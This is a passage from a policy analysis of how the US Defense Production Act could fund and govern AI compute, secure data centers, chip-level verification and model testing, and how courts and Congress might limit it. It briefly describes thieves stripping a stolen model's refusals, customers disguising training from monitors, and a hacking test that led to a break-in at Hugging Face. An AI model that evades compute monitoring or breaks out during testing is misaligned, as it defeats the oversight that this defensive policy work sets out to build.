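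A Title III grant could pay for a substation so that households don't have to. But the money would cover little on PJM's scale, because $6.5 billion is about 20 times the DPA Fund's regular appropriation for fiscal 2026. In March, large technology companies signed a White House pledge to pay the full cost of the power and infrastructure they need. But federal regulators and regional operators govern the wholesale market, while states oversee most household rates. Sofi pointed out that no single institution can decide who pays if a promised data center never opens.

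Title III also gives the government no power over state and local permits. The broad energy determination lets officials pay for permitting work, such as engineers and environmental studies, but a county board can still deny the permit. Many objections are about water, noise or land, and making transformers cheaper does not resolve them.

National defense may even be a reason to give factories priority over data centers. The PJM region has 55 percent of the country's titanium capacity, 31 percent of its steel capacity and 12 percent of its chip fabrication capacity, according to an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies that Sofi cited. In a major war, munitions factories there would need more electricity. A defense official with money for one new substation might reasonably build it for a steel mill instead of a data center.

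### The MP Materials stake

In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, an American company that mines rare earth elements used in powerful magnets. The deal was expected to make the Pentagon the company's largest shareholder. The Pentagon also guaranteed a minimum price for some of the company's output for ten years.

MP Materials told investors that the government bought its stock under section 303. The section does not mention buying shares, and some members of Congress asked for the legal basis. The government's best argument is that the section lets the president "make provision" for developing production capabilities. An opponent could argue that Congress listed purchases of goods but not of companies. Section 303 is a much clearer basis for the price guarantee, which resembles a purchase commitment.

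If the precedent holds, officials could take a stake in a chip-packaging company or an electrical transformer maker in return for funding a new plant. Taxpayers would share in any profits, which a grant does not allow. But the government would also have a financial interest in a company that it may regulate or buy from. A stake in a frontier developer would be especially awkward if officials later had to decide whether one of its models was too dangerous to sell.

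A $400 million investment would buy a tiny fraction of a leading AI developer, so this conflict is more likely with small suppliers. The MP Materials deal may also have used part of the $1 billion from the 2025 law, leaving less for the energy determinations.

### Industrial policy or a remedy for market failure?

Cato's Grabow complains that presidents of both parties stretch the meaning of national defense to subsidize industries they favor, and the Act's use for energy supports him. President Biden found solar panels and heat pumps essential to the national defense in 2022, and President Trump found the same about coal, petroleum and natural gas in 2026, although the country's military needs had not changed that much in four years.

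In *Executive Orders on AI*, a paper for the Mercatus Center, Mehra (2025) proposed limiting the Act to tangible crises of supply or production that affect national defense, not problems confined to one region or industry. She objected to the Biden administration's use of the Act during the infant formula shortage because parents could buy other brands and because, in her view, federal rules had helped make the market fragile.

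A national shortage of transformers would probably pass Mehra's test, since it affects military bases, hospitals and factories, but a subsidy to bring one more data center to Ohio probably would not. Her point about federal rules also applies to energy. In his determination on large-scale infrastructure, President Trump blamed "regulatory delays" as well as financing risks. If a slow permit is holding up a power plant, a subsidy compensates the builder for the delay without ending it.

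The Federation of American Scientists defended Title III as a way to correct market failures and reduce the risk of building new factories. A transformer maker with more orders than it can fill may still be afraid to expand, because demand is uncertain, as in PJM's forecasts, and could fall before a new factory has paid for itself. Each utility would benefit from the extra capacity, but none wants to pay for the whole factory. The government can take on part of that risk on everyone's behalf by committing to purchases.

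This is a good argument for grid equipment, the one major area that both Biden and Trump covered in their energy determinations. The argument is weaker for oil production, where high prices already give companies a reason to expand, and weaker still for data centers whose owners can easily raise the money themselves. The federation also questioned whether the government could carry out the April program, which would expand natural gas, coal, petroleum, grid equipment and other large projects all at once, without the staff or money to do so.

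Officials could meet some of the critics' objections by choosing tools that cost little when the market recovers. A commitment to buy unsold transformers might cost the government nothing if data-center demand keeps growing, and if demand collapses, the government gets transformers it can keep for emergencies. A grant to a profitable cloud company would leave the government with neither the money nor the equipment.

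## Could Title III buy safety capacity?

Title III could pay for some of the equipment, facilities and services that make AI safer. The best candidates are things that national defense needs but companies have little reason to supply, such as chips that record how much computation they do. Basic safety research may be just as valuable, but it is a poor fit for the law. In every case, the budget would limit the government to small projects.

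### What the law lets officials pay for

Section 303 lets the government buy an "industrial resource" or a "critical technology item", or help develop "production capabilities". Congress defined industrial resources as materials, services, processes or manufacturing equipment needed for an efficient and modern "national defense industrial base", meaning the domestic companies that supply national defense or could be expected to. A service such as testing AI software can therefore qualify if it helps those companies supply national defense, but not if it only benefits the public in general.

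A critical technology item is a material that uses or comes from a critical technology. Critical technologies include any technology the president designates as essential to the national defense. The designation could cover AI as a whole or something narrower, such as tamper-resistant chips.

Congress did not define "production capabilities". The term ordinarily means the ability to make something repeatedly, as a factory does. A lawyer could argue that a data center produces computing and that a laboratory produces test results, but a theorist's work is much harder to describe this way.

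Another clause in section 303 may suit AI better. It covers the use of "emerging technologies in security program applications" and the rapid transfer of commercial research to national defense. The government could use it to turn a company's secure chip prototype into a military product, but the clause does not explicitly cover paying for the original research.

The table applies these terms to five kinds of safety capacity. The dates are rough and assume that work starts in early 2027.

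| Candidate | Does the text cover it? | Could officials honestly make the findings? | Best tool | What would arrive, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data center hardened against state theft | Yes, if it serves national defense | Yes for the extra security, no for ordinary accelerators | Purchase commitment, equipment installation | A small site for running models by about 2029; large training sites later |
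| Chips that let outsiders verify their use | Yes, after a presidential designation | Probably | Development funding, then a purchase commitment | First chips in 2028–2031; wide use in 2032–2035 |
| Secure cluster for evaluation and alignment research | Yes for defense-related work | Only for security that the market lacks | Purchase for government use | Rented machines within months; a secure site in one to three years |
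| Commercial testing services | Yes for models used in defense or critical infrastructure | Yes for specialized tests, no for routine ones | Purchase commitment | Test reports within months |
| Salaries for basic safety research | Mostly no | No | A research grant under another law | Papers, on no fixed schedule |

### Data centers hardened against state theft

Someone who steals a model can run it without the developer's safeguards and retrain it to remove refusals. The strongest protection against such theft is known among security specialists as Security Level 5 (SL5), a term from a 2024 report by the research organization RAND. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted requirements for SL5 in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, with help from AI developers and government specialists. An SL5 site should plausibly withstand an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with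 up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure.

Their design keeps the network off the internet and puts the model's parameters in an isolated enclave inside it. A physical limit on the enclave's outgoing connection would prevent theft even if the other defenses failed. If the parameters take up 2 terabytes and the connection carries 1 megabit per second, copying the model would take about 185 days, but the connection could still send about 125,000 characters of text a second.

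Title III covers this kind of project fairly well. Section 302 allows loans for the "protection" of capacity and lists providers of critical infrastructure among the possible borrowers. Many of the parts are ordinary factory goods, such as shielded server cabinets and network encryptors. A grant to expand an encryptor factory would look much more like a typical Title III project than a grant for a whole data center would.

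Officials could honestly find that industry will not supply this level of security in time. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo gave two reasons. A company suffers only a fraction of the harm when someone steals or sabotages its model, and a company that spends heavily on security can fall behind rivals that do not. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank IAPS, also concluded that new AI data centers are not on track to resist advanced state attackers. It said security is simpler and cheaper to include at the outset, which favors paying for it before construction. But these arguments do not justify paying for the accelerators inside the data centers, because companies are already buying them.

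The largest cloud companies can borrow privately on reasonable terms, so a purchase commitment would work better for them than a loan. The Pentagon could promise to rent a certain amount of SL5 computing for up to ten years, the longest period that section 303 permits, and pay part of the price in advance.

Sites for running finished models are closest to ready. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concluded that companies could build them now with proven technologies, including data diodes, which let information travel only one way. Such a site would have fixed software and limited connections, so it would suit national security or emergency work better than a popular chatbot. RAND also recommended detailed design and prototypes first, so an agency could not simply order a finished facility.

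Training sites are harder to secure because machines that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data, and a tight limit on outgoing traffic would make it hard to spread a run across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues left open whether this is feasible. They also found security gaps in current accelerators. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on a separate processor to isolate their memory, and chip makers' security claims exclude physical attacks. Fixing such gaps takes years, so developers would have to involve chip makers early in the design.

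Nevo proposed that the Pentagon or the Energy Department start with small pilot sites and then lead construction of full-scale SL5 facilities, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. A $20 billion program would take about 62 years of regular appropriations to the DPA Fund at the fiscal 2026 level. Title III could realistically pay for a pilot, or for some of the parts.

Officials would also need a standard to check the finished site against. The SL5 standard is still a preliminary draft (version 0.1). The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) treats frontier training sites as a distinct class of infrastructure because they concentrate so much value in one place. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has drafted a guide to the differences between AI data centers and older supercomputers, according to the law firm alert *A New Framework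 for AI Data Center Security*. Until one of these drafts is final, a Title III contract would have to state its own requirements.

### Chips that let outsiders verify their use

If governments or companies agree to limit training, each will want evidence that the others are complying. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of chips, and found that those most useful for checking compliance with a treaty were also the least mature.

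One of these is on-chip metering, which counts the calculations an accelerator performs. Ansari compared three designs:

- Thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip, each of which stops working unless it receives a new license. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1 percent of an Nvidia H100.
- A separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure, which checks everything that goes into or out of the accelerator.
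- The performance counters that H100s already have. This is the cheapest design but also the weakest, because engineers made the counters for debugging and a chip's owner may be able to reach them through its firmware.

Ansari found no working prototype of on-chip metering good enough for governance. He cited an earlier estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and that it would take another four years to spread widely enough. A project that started in January 2027 would therefore produce its first chips between mid-2028 and early 2031, too late to help verify a pause in training next year.

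Checking a chip's location is much easier. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded request and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than about 1,500 kilometers away. Ansari cited an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. An agency could pay for that from its ordinary budget.

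Some verification needs no new hardware. In one test, software used power use, network traffic and similar signals to recognize AI training with 95 percent accuracy. But the test was on a cooperative system, and nobody has systematically checked how well the method works when customers disguise their activity.

Another approach is a cryptographic proof, which could show that a computer did a particular calculation without revealing the model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured how demanding such proofs are to produce for inference, light fine-tuning and small-scale training. The most demanding step changed with the software and the size of the job. The government would therefore be taking a risk if it financed a factory for chips that speed up only one step.

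The market finding is easiest to make for metering chips, since few customers will pay extra for a chip that monitors how they use it. It is harder to show that the chips are essential to the national defense, because there is no AI training treaty for them to verify. Officials would have a better case if they wanted the chips to track the military's own accelerators or detect whether exported chips had reached a hostile army.

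Title III's domestic source rule would also require a company to do substantially all of the work under the contract in the United States or another permitted country, and to buy most of its components from companies that do the same. An accelerator with Korean memory and Taiwanese packaging would probably fail this test, but a small security processor made in an American factory could pass.

Suppose the processor adds $1,000 to the cost of an accelerator. The government could pay for the design and then promise to cover the added cost for the first 50,000 units. The promise alone would amount to $50 million, and the design costs would push the project over the threshold at which it needs congressional authorization, unless the president waived that requirement.

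Ansari thought the chips would not have to be impossible to break into if inspectors could see that someone had tampered with one, as they can with the seals on nuclear material. This would make the first version easier to build, but somebody would have to inspect the chips regularly.

### A secure cluster for evaluation and alignment research

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. They need accelerators to train small models, examine larger ones and run thousands of tests. They also need good isolation when they test hacking ability, as shown by OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face during such a test.

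However, officials could not honestly find that industry is unable to supply an ordinary cluster, because cloud companies rent accelerators to anyone who can pay, even if researchers lack the money. They could make that finding for a cluster with much stronger isolation than companies currently offer, if a defense program needed it to test dangerous models.

At an assumed $2 an hour, $50 million would rent about 2,850 accelerators for a year, and at $4 it would rent half as many. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that building a data center with H100s in 2024 cost about $45,000 per accelerator. Spread over four years, with about 5 percent more for electricity, that comes to roughly $1.35 an hour before staff, repairs and profit. So $2 is a plausible price for the H100, an older chip, but not necessarily for a newer one.

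The same $50 million would build a cluster of about 1,060 H100s and power it for four years, providing nearly 50% more computing than renting. The government would have to pay extra for staff and strong security, and the chips would be out of date by the end. Renting makes more sense for an urgent set of tests, and buying for a permanent laboratory.

Neither option would give researchers enough compute to train a leading model. In a year, 2,850 accelerators provide about 1 million accelerator-days, a sixth of what the 60-day run in the earlier example needed. Researchers could still use them to do a great deal of testing.

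Section 303 lets the government buy goods "for Government use or resale", which suggests that an agency could buy computing time and resell it to universities at a discount. But the agency cannot resell a "commodity" below the current market price unless the president waives the rule. Computing time might not count as a commodity, since the Act treats services separately. It would be safer to buy a computing cluster for government use and let outside researchers work on it under contract.

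### Commercial testing services

The government could also support companies that test models for dangerous abilities. Testing is a service, so it can be an industrial resource. The link to national defense is clear if the Pentagon plans to use the model, and fairly clear if the tests measure whether the model could break into power-plant control systems. A test of whether a chatbot gives bad tax advice would not qualify.

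A purchase commitment would give a testing company a reason to hire staff before it had enough customers. Suppose the government promises to pay for up to 100 tests at $250,000 each. If developers order only 60, the government buys the other 40 for $10 million. The government could also order all 100 itself, so that developers would not be paying the companies that judge their models.

Testers still need access to a model, and Title III cannot compel a developer to give it. Commercial testers also cannot reproduce some of the methods that the National Security Agency, US Cyber Command and the CIA have, so Nevo wanted those agencies to attack important AI systems every quarter.

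An agency could buy ordinary tests through a normal contract. Title III would be useful only if too few companies could do the work and the government wanted to create more of them.

### Research salaries and loans to nonprofits

Basic safety research, such as work on why models deceive their users or how to tell what a model is really trying to do, may never lead to a product. Officials would have trouble calling it an industrial resource, and even more trouble showing that Title III is the most practical way to pay for it. Congress also said in the Act that the president should consider whether the production he supports can survive financially after the help ends, and a team that depends on grants cannot.

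Title III can cover salaries within a larger project, such as those of engineers designing a security processor. According to the Congressional Research Service, H.R. 7688, the House bill to renew the Act, would let agencies direct funding toward recruiting, training and keeping workers in "defense-critical occupations". Those jobs would have to relate directly to the funded project, so the change would help the staff of a secure cluster more than a university theorist.

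Section 302 seems more promising because it allows loans to "nonprofit research corporations" for developing technological processes. But officials have to judge whether the borrower is likely to repay, based on its expected earnings and collateral.

A nonprofit that borrowed $20 million for accelerators at 5 percent over five years would have to pay about $4.6 million a year. After two years it would still owe $12.6 million, but the machines would be worth only $10 million if they lost their value evenly over four years. The lender cannot rely on the collateral, so the nonprofit needs income.

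A nonprofit could repay a Title III loan by charging developers for tests or by getting a donor to promise the payments. It could also sign a long contract with the government, but then taxpayers would be funding the repayments, and a direct purchase would be simpler. A nonprofit with steady testing fees is a reasonable borrower, but one that publishes its research for free needs a grant.

A government-guaranteed private loan would be no easier to get, because section 301 normally requires the borrower to put up security worth at least 20 percent of the loan. Congress must also cap total lending beforehand.

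### Help in return for better security

In early 2025 the Institute for Progress proposed "Special Compute Zones", where the federal government would help companies build AI clusters of at least 5 gigawatts, about 50 times the size of the largest at the time. In return, companies would have to protect their models against state attackers. Intelligence agencies would help screen staff, track shipments of equipment and test the defenses.

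The proposal relies partly on the Act. Title I ratings would give priority to orders for gas turbines, transformers and switchgear, and Title III would provide loans with security conditions. Other laws would supply federal land, Energy Department loans and shorter environmental reviews.

The security conditions have a strong legal basis because companies would be free to turn down the help. The government already attaches similar conditions to other funding. Chip makers that took money under the CHIPS and Science Act had to agree not to expand certain advanced manufacturing in countries such as China, and the Commerce Department can take the money back if they break that agreement.

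However, money alone would not buy much influence over a large technology company. The institute itself estimates that electricity costs only about 5 percent as much as the rest of an AI data center, and these companies can easily borrow. Faster access to power is worth far more to them. The turbine maker GE Vernova was reportedly sold out beyond 2030, so a company might accept costly security rules to get a turbine two years sooner.

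The institute also made a more doubtful legal claim. The Act lets the government make loans "without regard to the limitations of existing law", with one exception. The institute argued that officials might use this clause to waive environmental reviews and perhaps override local zoning, though it acknowledged that projects under the Act have gone through environmental review so far. The clause is about how the government makes a loan, so it is a weak basis for exempting the borrower from local zoning.

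That matters because speed is the main thing the government has to offer. In the talk *Compute in America*, Datta, a co-author of the proposal, blamed slow permitting and the risk of lawsuits, rather than a lack of energy, for delaying data centers. If Title III cannot speed up permits, the government has to use other laws to deliver the most valuable part of the bargain.

Very large clusters also fit awkwardly with the Act's stated policy, which encourages the government to spread industrial facilities around the country so that an enemy cannot destroy many at once.

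### The scale of private investment

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to a Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware reported. The DPA Fund's $750 million carryover limit is about 0.1 percent of that amount.

The government therefore cannot use Title III to compete with private companies in building compute, and a safety project should not have that goal. Designing a security processor or testing a model costs far less than building the data centers that train the largest models. Even so, a $50 million project would take almost a sixth of the fund's regular appropriation for fiscal 2026, and it would compete for money with projects for missile parts and minerals.

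### Would secure compute speed up AI?

A secure data center could bring dangerous models sooner. Thiergart and colleagues designed SL5 mainly for a developer close to automating its own AI research, and the Institute for Progress wanted much larger training clusters. Public money for either would lower a developer's costs just when some people would most want that developer to slow down.

Even a cluster for safety tests could have this effect, because a developer that moved its tests to 2,850 government-funded accelerators could use the machines this freed for training. But adding those machines to a 60-day run on 100,000 accelerators would shorten it by less than two days. This answers the concern for a small testing cluster, but not for a 5-gigawatt zone.

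The government can also limit the side effect by choosing what to build. Nevo's pilot sites would run models but not do the main training. Some training is mostly inference, so this separation is imperfect, but a small site with fixed software would be poorly suited to much of that training.

The best reason to accept some of this risk is that theft speeds up AI too. A thief gets the model without paying to train it, and a careful developer gains little by delaying a release if someone else already has a copy. Nevo wrote that developing SL5 tools would not in itself slow AI progress. That may reassure companies, but it means people who want slower development would still need another way to get it.

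Developers may also not use what the government pays for. They could decide that an SL5 site is too inconvenient and leave it empty. Officials could reduce this risk by finding a military user first, or by requiring companies to use the site as a condition of other help. A secure site also has some value even before developers use it. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, which will be impossible if nobody has built the facilities or the chips.

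This argument is weaker for verification chips. If buyers can choose accelerators without meters, those with something to hide will buy them. The government would need a treaty, an export rule or a law to make the chips common, and Title III provides none of these.

Ordinary appropriations might be simpler than Title III, because Congress has to provide the money either way and a research agency can pay a scientist without claiming that the work is production. Nevo's plan, which doesn't mention the Act, works through the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the National Science Foundation and the defense research agency DARPA.

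Title III has advantages when the government wants companies to manufacture something. Officials can promise purchases for up to ten years, put government-owned machines in a private factory, and carry some unspent money over to later years. Nevo also suggested investing in American production of the most critical AI components and keeping a reserve of them. Title III would probably suit those parts of the plan better than a research grant.

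## What could courts block, and what may Congress change?

Courts would probably let the government put its own orders for servers and cloud time first, but probably not let it use the Act as a general license to control AI training. For orders between these two cases, much depends on whether officials can name a defense program that needs the scarce resource. Congress may settle some of these questions before any court does, because most of the Act expires on 11 December 2026 and a House committee has approved a substantial rewrite.

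### How a company would fight an order

A company that thinks an order is unlawful would most likely comply under protest and ask a federal court to block the order. Section 707 would protect the company from its other customers' claims in the meantime.

The company would first seek a temporary restraining order, an emergency ruling that usually lasts up to 14 days, and then a preliminary injunction, which can last until the case ends. For either, it must show that it is likely to win, that it would suffer harm that money could not repair, and that fairness and the public interest favor a pause. The government's strongest argument is the public interest. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), the Supreme Court lifted limits on the Navy's sonar exercises because it gave more weight to military readiness than to possible harm to whales.

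A cloud company might struggle to show irreparable harm, since it gets its normal price for a rated order. The developer that loses its cluster has a better case, because it falls months behind its competitors and section 707 prevents it from recovering the loss from the cloud company. If officials told a developer to retrain its model, the developer could add a First Amendment claim, and judges usually treat a loss of free speech as irreparable.

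The government might reply that the company should first ask Commerce for an exception. But the company must obey while it waits, so a judge might not require this step in an urgent case.

### How far judges defer to the president

Section 101 lets the president act when he "deems" it necessary or appropriate, and the Supreme Court reads such wording as giving him broad discretion. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), it held that courts cannot review how a president uses discretion that Congress has given him. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), it upheld travel restrictions under a law that required the president only to find that certain people's entry would harm the country. A judge is therefore unlikely to question a finding that the military needs 20,000 accelerators.

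Judges defer much less on what the Act means. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), they no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. A court would decide for itself whether the power to "allocate" facilities includes the power to leave them idle.

The most useful precedent on that point is *Steuart v. Bowles* (1944). Officials barred a fuel-oil dealer in Washington, D.C., from receiving oil for a year because it had broken rationing rules. They relied on a wartime law that let the president allocate materials "upon such conditions" as he deemed necessary, wording that Congress reused in the Act. The Supreme Court upheld the order, reasoning that a dealer who ignores rationing distributes a scarce product badly. It added that the case would be quite different if officials had acted for reasons unrelated to allocation or efficient distribution.

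*Steuart* supports the government when it restricts an owner so that a scarce resource reaches the right users. It would help Commerce defend a directive that reserved accelerators for fixing power-plant software, but would help much less in defending a ban on a training run that officials simply considered dangerous.

A court can also reject a reason that officials invented after making their decision, as the Supreme Court did in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), a case about a citizenship question on the census. As Anthropic did in California, a developer would look for public threats or internal messages showing that officials wanted to punish it.

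### How the Act treats rulemaking

Federal agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to them before the rule takes effect. Section 709 exempts rules under the Act from the general law on this procedure but requires a shorter version, with at least 30 days for comment. Officials can issue a temporary rule without waiting if they find that "urgent and compelling circumstances" make the delay impracticable.

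Section 101(d) is stricter about priority and allocation rules, which must follow the ordinary procedure, with exceptions for military functions and for agencies that have good cause to hurry. Commerce issued its 2026 order on battery scrap and tungsten about a week after the president's determination, too soon for a 30-day comment period. An agency that wanted to drop the shortage requirement from the allocation rules could therefore try to skip the comment period, but a court could decide that it lacked good cause.

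None of this applies to a single rated order, because an order to one supplier is not a rule. The exemption in section 709 does not affect the separate law on judicial review, so a company can still argue that Commerce acted arbitrarily or beyond its powers. That law does not cover the president, because the Supreme Court does not count him as an agency, so a company can argue only that he exceeded the Act or violated the Constitution.

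### The steel seizure case

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Truman had no power to do this.

The Act was already in force and then still included the power to requisition property, but Truman did not use that power. His lawyers told the Court that the procedure was too cumbersome and slow for the crisis. In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labor disputes and had decided against it.

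Courts usually apply the test from Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized his action, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when he acts against Congress's will. His power is strongest for rating a standard server order, which section 101 plainly allows, and weakest for seizing a data center, because Congress took away the requisition power. A ban on a training run is harder to classify, since Congress gave the president a broad allocation power without saying whether he could use it this way.

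The case also illustrates how fast courts can move. A judge refused to block the seizure on the first day, another granted an injunction after 22 days, and the Supreme Court ruled after 55. If a cloud company had to give up a cluster on the day a 60-day training run was due to start, a case on that timetable would end about when the run should have finished.

### The major questions doctrine and the 2026 tariff decision

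Under the major questions doctrine, a government that claims a power of great economic and political importance must show that Congress clearly granted it. Six justices applied this doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to reject a plan to move electricity generation away from coal under a little-used part of the Clean Air Act. A developer would argue that the government makes the same sort of claim if it licenses AI training under a 1950 law about industrial supply.

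President Trump had imposed tariffs under an emergency law that lets the president "regulate" imports. On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the law did not authorize tariffs.

Only Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett relied on the major questions doctrine, and they refused to make an exception to it for emergencies or foreign affairs. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson reached the same result by reading the law in the ordinary way and thought the doctrine unnecessary. Justices Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito dissented, and Kavanaugh argued that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs.

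The tariff decision therefore produced no majority for the doctrine, but it should still worry a government that wants to limit AI training. All six justices in the majority declined to find a large, unmentioned power in a general verb, and "allocate" is also a general verb. The dissenters might not side with the government either, because limiting an American company's training in Ohio is mostly a domestic matter, though government lawyers would try to present it as national security.

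The government's best defense is to keep the order narrow. A directive that moves one computing cluster to defense work for six months resembles what Commerce has done with metals. A rule that makes every developer seek permission to train above a certain size would look like a new regulatory system that Congress has not created.

### Would the government have to pay?

The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. A company would normally bring a large claim in the Court of Federal Claims. Such a claim could win the company money afterward but would rarely stop an order.

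A supplier has little to claim for a rated order because the government pays the usual price. A set-aside would give it a stronger claim. If Commerce made a cloud company keep 60,000 accelerators idle for 90 days and no order followed, the company would lose $259 million in revenue, the amount the Pentagon paid in the earlier example.

A company ordered to stop using a data center for training might lose a claim for compensation. In 1942 the government ordered nonessential gold mines to close so that miners and equipment could go to more useful work. The owners sought compensation, but the Supreme Court rejected their claim in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958) because the government had restricted the mines without taking them over. The data center order would closely resemble the mine closures. Modern courts might be more sympathetic to the owner, especially outside a major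 war. They would consider how much the company lost, what it had reasonably expected and what kind of restriction the government imposed.

An older precedent, *Omnia Commercial v. United States* (1923), weighs against displaced customers. In the First World War, the government took a steel mill's whole output, including steel that Omnia had a contract to buy cheaply. The Court held that the government had ended the contract but had not taken it, so it owed Omnia no compensation. An AI developer that lost its reserved cloud time would probably lose a similar claim.

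The developer could point instead to *International Paper v. United States* (1931), where the government took all the power from a plant at Niagara Falls. This cut off water that a paper company had a right to use, and the Court ordered the government to pay the company. A developer is closer to the paper company than to Omnia if it has an exclusive lease on a particular building and its machines, but not if it merely bought computing hours.

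If officials took a copy of a model and revealed how it worked, the developer could also seek payment for its trade secrets, which the Supreme Court has recognized as property.

### The orders from safest to weakest

Only the first two places in this ranking are based on long practice. The ranking of the others is a matter of judgment, and facts such as an actual attack could move an order higher.

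1. A rating on standard servers or cloud time for an approved military program. The Pentagon places hundreds of thousands of rated orders a year, and the text of section 101(a) covers them.
2. A survey of computing capacity. Section 705 exists for this purpose. Detailed questions about safety tests are somewhat weaker because the link to industrial capacity is less direct.
3. A rating on access to a model that is already on sale, for testing on the usual terms. The product exists, but officials need a program that covers the tests.
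4. An allocation order that moves accelerators to a specific defense project during a shortage. It fits *Steuart*, though Commerce must show that ratings would not be enough.
5. Nationwide control of accelerator sales. The scrap order is a recent precedent, but the president must make findings, and the effect on the economy would be far larger.
6. An order to supply a model without its contractual limits. The model itself would not change, but the company may not offer those terms to anyone.
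7. A directive to stop one training run that threatens critical infrastructure. The purpose counts as national defense, but nobody else needs the machines.
8. An order to retrain a model. Officials would be demanding a new product from engineers they cannot compel to work, and the developer could add a First Amendment claim.
9. A general limit on training, or a licensing system. This has the same problem as stopping a single run and invites the major questions doctrine as well.
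10. Seizure of a data center or a developer. Congress removed this power from the Act.

Title III is not on the list because companies agree to take its funding. A rival or a local resident might challenge a grant, but the company receiving it has no reason to.

### The expiry date

According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has renewed parts of the Act at least 53 times since 1950, sometimes for five years and sometimes for a few months. It has let the Act lapse at least twice in the past 40 years. The first of these lapses ran from October 1990 to August 1991, which included the Gulf War.

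The second lapse began after 30 September 2025, when the Act expired on the same day as the government's funding. A stopgap law revived the Act in November and kept it in force until 30 January 2026, and Congress then extended it to 30 September. The current stopgap law moved the expiry date to 11 December. The president signed that law on 2 September, according to Smith (2026), *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*.

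The Congressional Record shows that the extension was a separate provision of that law, outside the part that funds the government. Congress could therefore pass another stopgap without a similar provision and let the Act expire.

As of 4 December 2026, Congress had not agreed on what to do. The White House budget office was planning for a stopgap through 31 March (Akin, *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps*, 2026). But CBS News reported that Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, preferred one until February. The White House also sent Congress a list of changes it wanted in the stopgap, including money for 22 Pentagon programs (Rosenberg, *White House Sends Congress ‘Anomalies’ Requests for Stopgap Funding*, 2026). It is unclear whether the administration has asked for the Act's extension.

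The annual defense policy bill could also extend the Act. House and Senate negotiators were still working on the fiscal 2027 version, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*, and it is unclear whether either chamber's text renews the Act. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) forecast in late October that Congress might pass one large package, a short stopgap with a few narrow extensions, or a mixture. The short stopgap now looks most likely, and it may well include the Act because Congress attached an extension of the Act to the last stopgap.

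The Democratic majorities elected in November take over on 3 January 2027, so a short extension to March would let them write the next renewal. Senator Warren, who accused Hegseth of extortion for threatening Anthropic, is the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, which handles the law. She could ask for a rule against using the Act to change a developer's terms. But President Trump could veto a bill that took away powers he wants, so Democrats would probably have to attach such a rule to something he needs.

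### What happens if the Act lapses

A lapse would end Title I, Title III and most of Title VII. Four sections have no expiry date:

- section 104, on wage and price controls;
- section 707, which protects companies that obeyed orders;
- section 708, on voluntary agreements;
- section 721, on government review of foreign investments.

If the Act expired, officials could not place new rated orders, issue new allocation orders or sign new Title III deals. Section 717 protects contracts, guarantees and other commitments that the government made before the expiry date. If the Energy Department had already promised to buy 10,000 transformer monitors, for example, it would still have to buy them.

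The status of an unfinished rated order is less certain. The contract to deliver the servers would remain binding, and the government could sue if they arrived late. But the duty to fill that order ahead of other customers' orders comes from Title I, and a supplier could argue that the duty ended when Title I did. The government would answer that the priority was one of the obligations section 717 preserves.

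If a cloud company kept putting rated orders ahead of other customers after 11 December, those customers could argue that it was no longer complying with a legal order and had lost the protection of section 707. Its lawyers would probably ask the Pentagon for written instructions. A company that willfully disobeyed a rated order before the lapse could still face prosecution afterward, because a general federal law preserves penalties under expired statutes.

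An allocation order depends even more directly on Title I. Commerce would have trouble enforcing the scrap order, for example.

The armed forces have some options outside the Defense Production Act. The Selective Service Act lets the president place compulsory orders for certain military goods and take over a plant that refuses to fill them. In January 1991, during the Defense Production Act's first lapse, President George H. W. Bush delegated this power and a similar wartime one so that military orders could keep their priority. The Selective Service Act could cover accelerators for a weapons system, but it fits cloud time poorly because it applies to "articles or materials". Civilian agencies that want to test AI models could not use it.

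Under *Youngstown*, a president would have a weak argument for acting without a statute, and a weaker one if Congress had just let the relevant law expire.

### What H.R. 7688 would change

The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 7688, would extend the Defense Production Act to 30 September 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 and reported it on 15 April 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service, no senator had introduced a matching bill by mid-August. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

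| Change | Effect on AI uses |
|---|---|
| In section 101(a), the president must find an action "necessary", where he may now find it "necessary or appropriate" | Harder to compel one developer when others would sell a similar model |
| Control of a material's civilian distribution needs a declared emergency or disaster and may last one year, plus up to 180 days | Nationwide limits on accelerator sales become temporary |
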